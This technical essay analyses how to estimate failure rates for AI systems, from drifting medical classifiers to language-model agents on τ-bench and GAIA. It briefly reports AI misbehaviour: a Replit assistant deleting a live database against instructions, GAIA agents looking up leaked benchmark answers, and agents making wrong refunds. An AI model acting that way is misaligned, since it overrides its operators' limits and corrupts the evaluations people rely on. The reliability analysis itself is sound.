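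*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) examined longer-term changes in models that predict suicide risk by comparing older models with ones trained in the current year. Models trained on pooled data had an AUROC 5.1% lower after two years, on average, and 12.1% lower after eight. The paper's own method, designed to resist drift, reduced these losses to 2.6% and 7.7%. A third method lost only 5.2% over eight years, but mainly because it was less accurate to begin with, so a stable error rate is not necessarily a low one.

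Performance often declines over time, but not always. An older study by Vela and colleagues found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against treating that figure as the share of pathology tools that will get worse. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs found 84.6% of cases in one period and 90.9% in a later one. It analysed only 46 scans in the first period and 40 in the second, so the improvement may well be due to chance.

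Recent evidence of this kind is much scarcer for cars. Pan and colleagues point out that companies often keep detailed field data to themselves.

### What an update does to the evidence

Developers usually respond to drift by updating the model, but the existing failure data then come from a version no longer in use. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, a developer updated a tool in months 9 and 15 of live monitoring, each time changing the model's design and adding training data. The tool's accuracy was measured again after each update. A failure rate averaged over the whole period would have combined data from three versions.

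An update can also leave the failure rate nearly unchanged while changing which cases fail. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial model on 117,709 examinations from Norway's breast-screening programme. Of 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, the old version gave its highest risk score to 90 and the new version to 89. But the new version gave a lower score to 24 of those 90 cancers and the highest score to 23 others. For cancers found at screening, the share with the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%.

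When a fault tree includes a camera's detector and a lidar as two safeguards, an update that leaves the detector's miss rate unchanged still makes the car less safe if the detector now misses the same pedestrians as the lidar. The analyst therefore needs to measure both the miss rate and the dependence between the two safeguards again after an update.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that testing must start again after any change unless someone can justify keeping the old data. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. The same concern is greater when a network is retrained, because retraining can change its answer to any input.

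Discarding all the old evidence is expensive, but conservative Bayesian inference offers a way to keep some of it. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure probability and updates it with test results. Few assessors could defend every detail of such a distribution. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only a few statements about the distribution, then reports the lowest confidence given by any distribution that fits them.

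Suppose an assessor wants to claim that a car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Before any testing, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 20% lies just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After 200 scenarios without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

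0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999²⁰⁰) = 0.827.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to a car that has driven in a city in winter and now has to drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises the reported confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. By the paper's estimate, the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off because more winter driving can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe as winter.

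The reported figures seem too high for a worst case. The formula above gives 82.7% without the winter evidence, and a distribution that satisfies all the stated conditions gives 84.7% with it. The benefit of the winter evidence would then be two percentage points instead of five and a half.

The method also covers only changes in the car's surroundings. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work. Their 90% comes from comparing how often difficult scenarios occur, which supports carrying evidence over when the mix of scenarios changes. Retraining may also change the miss rate within difficult scenarios, so the assessor needs other grounds for believing that the new version is no worse. One option is to run both versions on the same recordings, as Larsen and colleagues did with mammograms.

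Old records are also more useful if they include the type of each failure. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who ignores whether the error was a false alarm or a missed danger needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who considers the type needs about ten trillion. Salako and Muhammad add that their results apply only between significant updates or changes of environment.

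### What testing can establish

Engineers disagree about whether a failure probability for software is meaningful. Pai and Dong and colleagues hold that it is meaningful for any stated distribution of inputs, as the long-run share of wrong answers. On this view, the probability changes when the inputs drift but remains meaningful, so this summer's inputs have a different failure probability from last winter's.

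Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption that software has the same probability of success each time it runs. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails the next day. The example is a good warning about tests but a less convincing argument against failure probabilities. The program has a definite failure rate over many years, and a test during those 35,040 hours would miss the failure because the period includes no leap day. Testing a thousand cars for one sunny month would similarly miss failures that occur only in bad weather.

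Littlewood and Strigini, like Butler and Finelli, accept that software in a changing environment fails with some probability, but object that testing can't show that the probability is extremely low. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a test of one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

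Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from tests without failures. If an observer has no other evidence and a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Any stronger claim depends on what the observer believed before the test. Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that assessors must then ask whether to trust the simulator and the rule that decides which answers are right. They also deny having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

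The two positions are compatible, because one is about what a failure probability means and the other is about how low a probability a test can support. The second objection matters much less for degraded states. The detector in the earlier fault tree misses 9.1% of pedestrians in its degraded state and 0.1% in its normal state. If failures are independent, estimating each rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 1,000 encounters for the degraded state and about 100,000 for the normal state. The degraded state, whose rate is easier to measure, also accounts for 0.0091 of the total miss probability of 0.0110.

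Degraded states are also harder because their failures are more likely to cluster and their error rates may vary more between episodes. With a dispersion of 3, as at Pony AI, the 1,000 encounters become 3,000, and they should come from many different episodes of fog. Anyone who takes the first position would then record the model version, dates, places and definition of a miss with the 9.1%, and measure the rate again when any of them changes.

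The second position limits what an analyst can claim about the normal state and the whole vehicle. According to figures Daniels and Tudor reproduce from IEC 61508, a safety function that acts only on demand needs 300 failure-free demands for the lowest integrity level and 300,000 for the highest, at 95% confidence. A function that works continuously needs three billion failure-free hours for the highest level. In their motorway study, Oboril and colleagues set a looser limit of one severe miss per 200,000 hours, but demonstrating even that would take about 600,000 hours without a severe miss. Measurements in fog cannot replace those hours, because they contain no information about rare failures in clear weather.

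If such a test is impossible, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices. The operator can keep the system out of service, deploy it with limited confidence that it meets its requirement, or set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. They regard setting a less demanding requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence alone cannot settle.

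## States for general-purpose language models

The earlier methods depend on three properties of a pedestrian detector: it receives one kind of input, each input has a right answer, and the frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image. A general-purpose language model, which writes text in response to a request called a prompt, has none of these properties.

People can ask a language model about anything, so nobody can list its operating conditions or look up how common each one is. The analyst has to choose one use first, such as summarising the manuals for a company's pumps, and estimate an operational profile for that use. Even then, a task often has no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same manual may not share a sentence, so engineers have to mark each summary against a list of requirements instead of comparing it with a stored answer.

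The same prompt can also produce different outputs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Engineers can switch off this randomness in many models, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list causes of variation that remain, such as rounding differences and the number of other requests on the server. The earlier formula for the failure probability gave each input x a value I(x) of 0 or 1. For a language model, the analyst has to replace I(x) with r(x), the probability that a run on prompt x fails:

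P(failure) = Σ r(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

A failure probability of 10% can then mean that every prompt fails one time in ten, or that one prompt in ten always fails.

### Seven states for one answer

Suppose a model summarises a water pump manual for technicians who replace the pump's seals. The summary must contain 20 items, such as cutting the power, releasing the pressure and tightening the cover bolts to 45 newton metres. Each summary is in one of seven states. The figures are invented.

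| State | Example | Share of summaries | Probability of harm | Harms per million summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | All 20 items are right | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | A part number is missing | 0.050 | 0.002 | 100 |
| Wrong and detectable | Bolts tightened to 450 newton metres | 0.015 | 0.01 | 150 |
| Wrong and plausible | Bolts tightened to 54 newton metres | 0.010 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
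| Refused or abstained | The model reports that the scan is illegible | 0.015 | 0.001 | 15 |
| Malformed or late | The text breaks off halfway | 0.009 | 0.001 | 9 |
| Harmful side effect | The model overwrites the original manual | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| **All** | | **1.000** | | **3,274** |

The model fails on 10% of summaries, but this rate is a poor measure of risk. Errors that look plausible affect only 1% of summaries but cause 61% of the harm. Eliminating omissions would halve the failure rate but reduce the harm by only 3%.

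One summary can omit an item, give a wrong value and arrive late, so the states overlap unless the analyst fixes an order for checking them. A sensible order is to check for harmful side effects, then whether a usable summary arrived in time, then for wrong statements, and then for missing items. A late summary with a wrong bolt setting then counts as late, because nobody will use it. The "complete and correct" state also excludes summaries with false additions, so every summary has a state.

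Whether an error is detectable or plausible depends on the checks in place. Suppose software compares every number in the summary with the numbers in the manual. It flags 450, which appears nowhere in the manual, but passes 54, which is the setting for a different set of bolts. A better check would move some errors from plausible to detectable even if the model stayed the same, much as a new planner can change a detector's failure rate.

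The "incomplete" state fails the earlier test that errors in one state should have similar consequences. A technician can phone for a missing part number, but has no reason to suspect that an instruction to release the pressure is missing, and someone can be injured as a result. The analyst should therefore mark the safety-critical items in advance and count the omission of any of them as a plausible error.

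The last state exists only if the model can act as well as write. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Such events are rare and plausible errors are hard to spot, so measuring either state takes a lot of data. To estimate the 1% share of plausible errors with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, an expert would have to check about 10,000 summaries against the manual.

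### Pass marks and answer keys

A summary with 19 of the 20 items right is a partial failure. It counts as a failure in the risk model only if it falls below the pass mark. Suppose that on a harder manual, 62% of summaries have all 20 items right, 20% have 19, 9% have 18, 5% have 17, 2% have 16, and 2% have fewer.

| Items needed to pass | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 38% |
| 19 | 18% |
| 18 | 9% |
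| 17 | 4% |
| 16 | 2% |

The failure rate for the same summaries varies by a factor of 19. A pass mark of 18 also weights all items equally, so a summary could pass without the instruction to release the pressure. A better rule is to require every safety-critical item and apply the pass mark only to the rest.

Public benchmarks also use graded scores. BullshitBench contains 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, and grades each response as clear pushback, partial pushback or accepted nonsense. The Decoder (2026) reports a pushback rate of about 45% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about 35% for GPT-5.5 Pro. If those rates include only clear pushback, GPT-5.5 fails on about 55% of the questions, and counting partial pushback as a pass would lower that failure rate.

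Errors in test tasks can affect the measured failure rate as much as the pass mark does. τ-bench tests agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. In its airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. Twenty-four of the 50 original airline tasks contain errors, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a results page from Rabanser's group, lists a success rate for GPT-5.2 of 51.6% on all 50 tasks and 67.7% on the 26 without known errors. Removing the faulty tasks cuts the failure rate from 48% to 32%, with no change in the agent.

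### Token, answer, task and session

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At most points many different tokens would do equally well, and one bad choice early on can commit the rest of the answer to the same mistake. Calculating an answer's error rate from a fixed error rate per token, with independent errors, is therefore unrealistic. On those assumptions, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per token would put an error in about 5% of 500-token answers. Tokens also have the same drawback as camera frames, because neighbouring ones are closely related and no harm depends on any single one.

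An answer, meaning one complete reply, is the natural unit for the pump summary, but a task can involve dozens of answers and tool calls. If an agent needs ten answers to complete a task and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently, 40% of tasks will contain an error. But an agent may correct some of its errors, for example by opening the right file after opening the wrong one. If it corrects half of them, the share of tasks with an uncorrected error falls to 22%. Analysts therefore have to measure the failure rate of whole tasks, just as they have to measure a car's failure rate over whole encounters.

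A session is a series of tasks in one continuous conversation. It is the right unit when a problem carries over from one task to the next. For example, if the language model misreads a pump's model number at the start, every later answer may be about the wrong pump.

For most risk models the task is the best unit, because harm usually depends on whether the whole job was done correctly. Whichever unit analysts choose, they also need the total number of units, called the exposure. Pan and colleagues note that incident records for AI systems rarely include the exposure, so a list of 30 incidents cannot be converted into a rate.

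### Eight successes in a row

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, and a company needs it to do the same task correctly eight times in a row. If every task has a 90% chance of success on each independent run, the probability of eight successes is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If the agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, the probability of eight successes on a randomly chosen task is 90%. In general, this probability is the average of s⁸ across tasks, where s is the agent's success probability on a given task.

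| Success probability | Eight successes in a row | Two runs both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | 1% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% | 2% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 10% |

The last column applies to a system that retries once after a failure. Retrying works very well when failures are random but doesn't help when the same tasks always fail, so the agent in the last row gains nothing from it. That agent is still better for repeated work, and it is easier to use safely because a company can find the tasks that always fail and give them to people.

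Real agents fall between these extremes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has published tens of thousands of agent runs, many of them repeats of the same task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

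### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues have measured this kind of behaviour most thoroughly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 clean τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious each violation was.

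They group the results under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency of outcomes, they score each task as

consistency = (2s − 1)²,

where s is the observed share of successful runs, and average the scores over the tasks. The score is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. An earlier version of the formula contained a mistake, which Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. It gave zero to any task whose runs were not unanimous, so four successes in five scored 0 instead of 0.36.

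The table shows GPT-5.5, one of the newest models tested, using figures from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page for τ-bench.

| Measure | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with tool faults ÷ normal accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
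| Calibration error | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Share of runs without a rule violation | 0.99 | 0.94 |

An analyst can use the consistency score to derive a more useful figure, the probability that two runs of the same task both fail. The τ-bench results fit three runs of each task better than five. Three runs would mean 62 successes in 78 runs, with the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks. On those numbers, two runs of the same task both fail 14% of the time, compared with 4% if failures were independent. A fault tree that multiplied the two failure probabilities would understate the chance of both attempts failing by a factor of more than three.

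The consistency score has two weaknesses as a measure of risk. It is too high when there are few runs, because even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.33 over three runs and 0.20 over five. It is also high when an agent fails consistently. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows a score of 0.76 on τ-bench for a model that succeeded only 20.5% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability across the 15 models improved far more slowly than accuracy over two years, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but one model lost about a third of its accuracy when the question was reworded. An operational profile for a language model therefore has to include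 the different ways people phrase the same request.

Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6% of its τ-bench runs, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where low counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An average above 0.5 means that at least one violation was of high severity. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall score so that good results on other measures cannot hide severe violations.

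That overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, so it is unsuitable for a fault tree. GPT-5.5's score of 0.89 on τ-bench, reported on Princeton's *Agent* page, does not mean that the model works 89% of the time. The tests also used only one software setup per benchmark, and different tools or instructions around the same model could produce different results.

### Abstaining and knowing when to abstain

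Declining to write a summary is usually less dangerous than writing a plausible wrong one, so the risk depends on how often the model abstains when it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions, measures wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Zieminski quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

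These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest share recorded on the benchmark at the time. The other 43% divide into 37% wrong answers (0.86 × 0.43) and 6% abstentions. Coverage is therefore 94%, and the selective error rate is 37/94, or 39%. A model with the 36% rate and an accuracy of 40% would be wrong on 22% of all questions and abstain on 38%. It would give fewer correct answers than GPT-5.5 but also make fewer errors. Which model is safer depends on what happens to the questions it leaves unanswered.

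A system can also treat a low-confidence answer as an abstention, provided the model's stated confidence reliably separates correct answers from wrong ones. On GAIA, the most accurate of the 15 agents succeeded 79.2% of the time, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, little better than chance. Another agent succeeded 68.5% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a calibration error of only 0.03. The less accurate agent might be the better choice for unattended work if a human can take over when an answer is rejected.

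Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination on GAIA had stagnated or got worse. They collected confidence scores only after the task was finished, so even a good score would come too late to prevent a harmful action during the task.

### Longer tasks and longer contexts

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured this in 10,664 runs on four kinds of task of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit among three simple curves was geometric decay, in which each extra step multiplies the probability of success by the same factor. If the factor is 0.99, an agent succeeds on 82% of tasks with 20 steps, 67% with 40 and 37% with 100. In the other eight combinations, performance followed a threshold or cliff, and strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical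 length before failing.

Under geometric decay, an analyst can estimate the success rate at 40 steps from the rate at 20, but if the rate drops abruptly somewhere between the two, a perfect score at 20 steps is no evidence about 40. The number of steps usually grows together with the length of the context, the text the model has to take into account, so these results do not show how much of the decline comes from the longer context itself. Separating the causes would require adding irrelevant text without adding steps.

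Other researchers measure length by how long a person would need for the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then has a half-life:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate. With a half-life of two hours, an agent succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of less than two minutes.

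In later fits to METR's data, success falls more slowly on long tasks than this formula predicts. In February 2026, Ord concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. For example, the pattern would appear if half the tasks of every length had a half-life of one hour and the other half had one of eight hours.

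| Human time | Success, hard tasks | Success, easy tasks | Success, all tasks | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

If every task had the same constant hazard, a success rate of 71% at one hour would fall to 50% at two hours and 25% at four. The combined success rate falls more slowly, even though the hazard is constant within each task, because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy half of the tasks.

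One way to tell the difference is to repeat runs. In the table, both of two runs of a one-hour task succeed 55% of the time, the same rate as one run of a two-hour task. Zhao proves that this equality holds for any mixture of constant hazards, as long as repeated runs are independent for a given task and the mixture is the same at every length. Two successes at one hour should be as likely as one success on a task longer than two hours if the hazard falls during a task, or shorter than two hours if it rises.

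Zhao applied this test to two overlapping releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. For the typical leading model, two successes at a given length were as likely as one success at about 1.3 times that length in the earlier release and 1.4 times in the later one. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the earlier release, the results for all five leading models suggested a rising hazard, as would happen if errors compound. The results from the later release were less clear, because no leading model differed significantly from a constant hazard when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on.

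The explanation may be a rising hazard, or it may be that human time is a poor measure of difficulty, so that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao points out that only testing the same task at several lengths could settle this. A constant hazard is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but unreliable for tasks much longer or shorter than those tested. The analyst should measure success at the task lengths the agent will face, especially at the high success rates required for a risk model.

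### Degraded service as a lasting state

Each of the seven states describes a single answer. A language model can also stay degraded for weeks, because companies continually change the servers it runs on and the software it is part of. Anthropic has published accounts of several such periods. Its Claude models kept responding throughout, so checking only whether the service was running would not have revealed a problem.

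| Cause | Period | Who was affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | Up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour | Users' complaints |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | Users of Claude Code who kept the default | Users' complaints |
| Loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Users' complaints |
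| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 – 20 April 2026 | Users of Claude Code on three models | Wider tests during the investigation |

The 16% comes from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes the company's dates for that bug and for two others, one that lasted from 26 August to 5 September and an earlier one that affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

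The share of requests affected understates what some users experienced, because once a server of the wrong type had answered a request, the same type usually answered the follow-up requests too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. If the system had chosen a server independently for each request, a person who sent 20 requests in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, would have had a 97% chance of reaching a wrong one. Instead, the poor answers were concentrated among fewer people, some of whom received many in a row. Treating these failures as independent would be the same mistake as treating neighbouring camera frames as independent.

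Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the three problems in 2026 affected Claude Code and related products but not the underlying models. The first was a deliberate reduction in how long the model reasoned by default, made to speed it up. The second was a bug in a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. The bug deleted it on every later turn, so the model continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic does not report what share of requests each problem affected.

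At least one of the problems was present on about 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. Each affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. InfoQ (2026) reports that many employees were not using the public version of the software, and that the company's tests were too narrow to detect the effect of the short-answer instruction. A wider set of tests eventually showed a drop of 3% on one evaluation.

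A drop of this size is hard to detect. If the drop were from an 80% success rate to 77%, a test would need about 2,900 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but a benchmark of 26 or 165 tasks would still be far too small without many repeats.

InfoQ describes an outside audit that also found signs of the problem. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had shifted from studying existing code before changing it to making changes straight away. This kind of behavioural measure can use every session, including the many in which nobody knows whether the final answer was right. However, Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, and a change in behaviour does not by itself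 show that errors have increased.

In a risk model, the service's condition belongs on an earlier branch than the seven states, as fog does in the car's event tree. Each condition then needs its own seven probabilities. Suppose plausible errors affect 1% of pump summaries in normal service and 3% in degraded service, and 5% of sessions are degraded. The overall share is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.03 = 1.1%, barely above the normal 1%, but a technician who works through a long degraded session faces three times the normal risk. If the model both writes the summary and checks it, the degradation also makes the check less reliable.

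### A right answer from invalid reasoning

Pan and colleagues would define failure more strictly. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and under this definition a correct answer is a reasoning failure if the steps leading to it are invalid. For example, a model might take the bolt setting from the manual of another pump that uses the same bolts. The summary would be correct, but the same method could give a dangerous answer for a pump with different bolts.

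Researchers at Princeton found that agents tested on the GAIA benchmark had often gone straight to websites with copies of its answers. Those agents' correct answers were no evidence that they could answer questions whose answers nobody had posted online. The researchers blocked the sites they knew about. If they had looked only at the final answers, they would have overestimated how well the agents would do in actual use.

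Correct answers that a language model reaches by luck should not count as failures in a risk model. A technician who tightens a pump's bolts to the correct setting comes to no harm, however the language model arrived at that setting. The next pump is a separate demand, and if the language model gets that one wrong, the risk model counts a failure then. Counting the lucky answer as well would count the same weakness twice.

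Invalid reasoning is also hard to identify. Pan and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may be a justification written after the answer, so it can contain an error that didn't affect the answer, or look sound when the answer was a guess. Judges can also reject valid reasoning by mistake. If 900 of 1,000 summaries are correct and a judge wrongly rejects the reasoning behind 5% of those 900, the judge adds 45 false failures to the 100 real ones and raises the measured failure rate from 10% to 14.5%.

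This definition is more persuasive when the reasoning leads to an action. An agent that deletes a file after wrongly deciding it has permission has failed even if nobody needed the file. But the analyst can count the deletion itself as a failure, because it breached the agent's permissions, without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

The nuclear valve studies stopped counting degraded valves as failures, and engineers can treat invalid reasoning the same way. They can record it separately, use it to decide which manuals to test next, and count only the wrong summaries when they estimate the failure probability.
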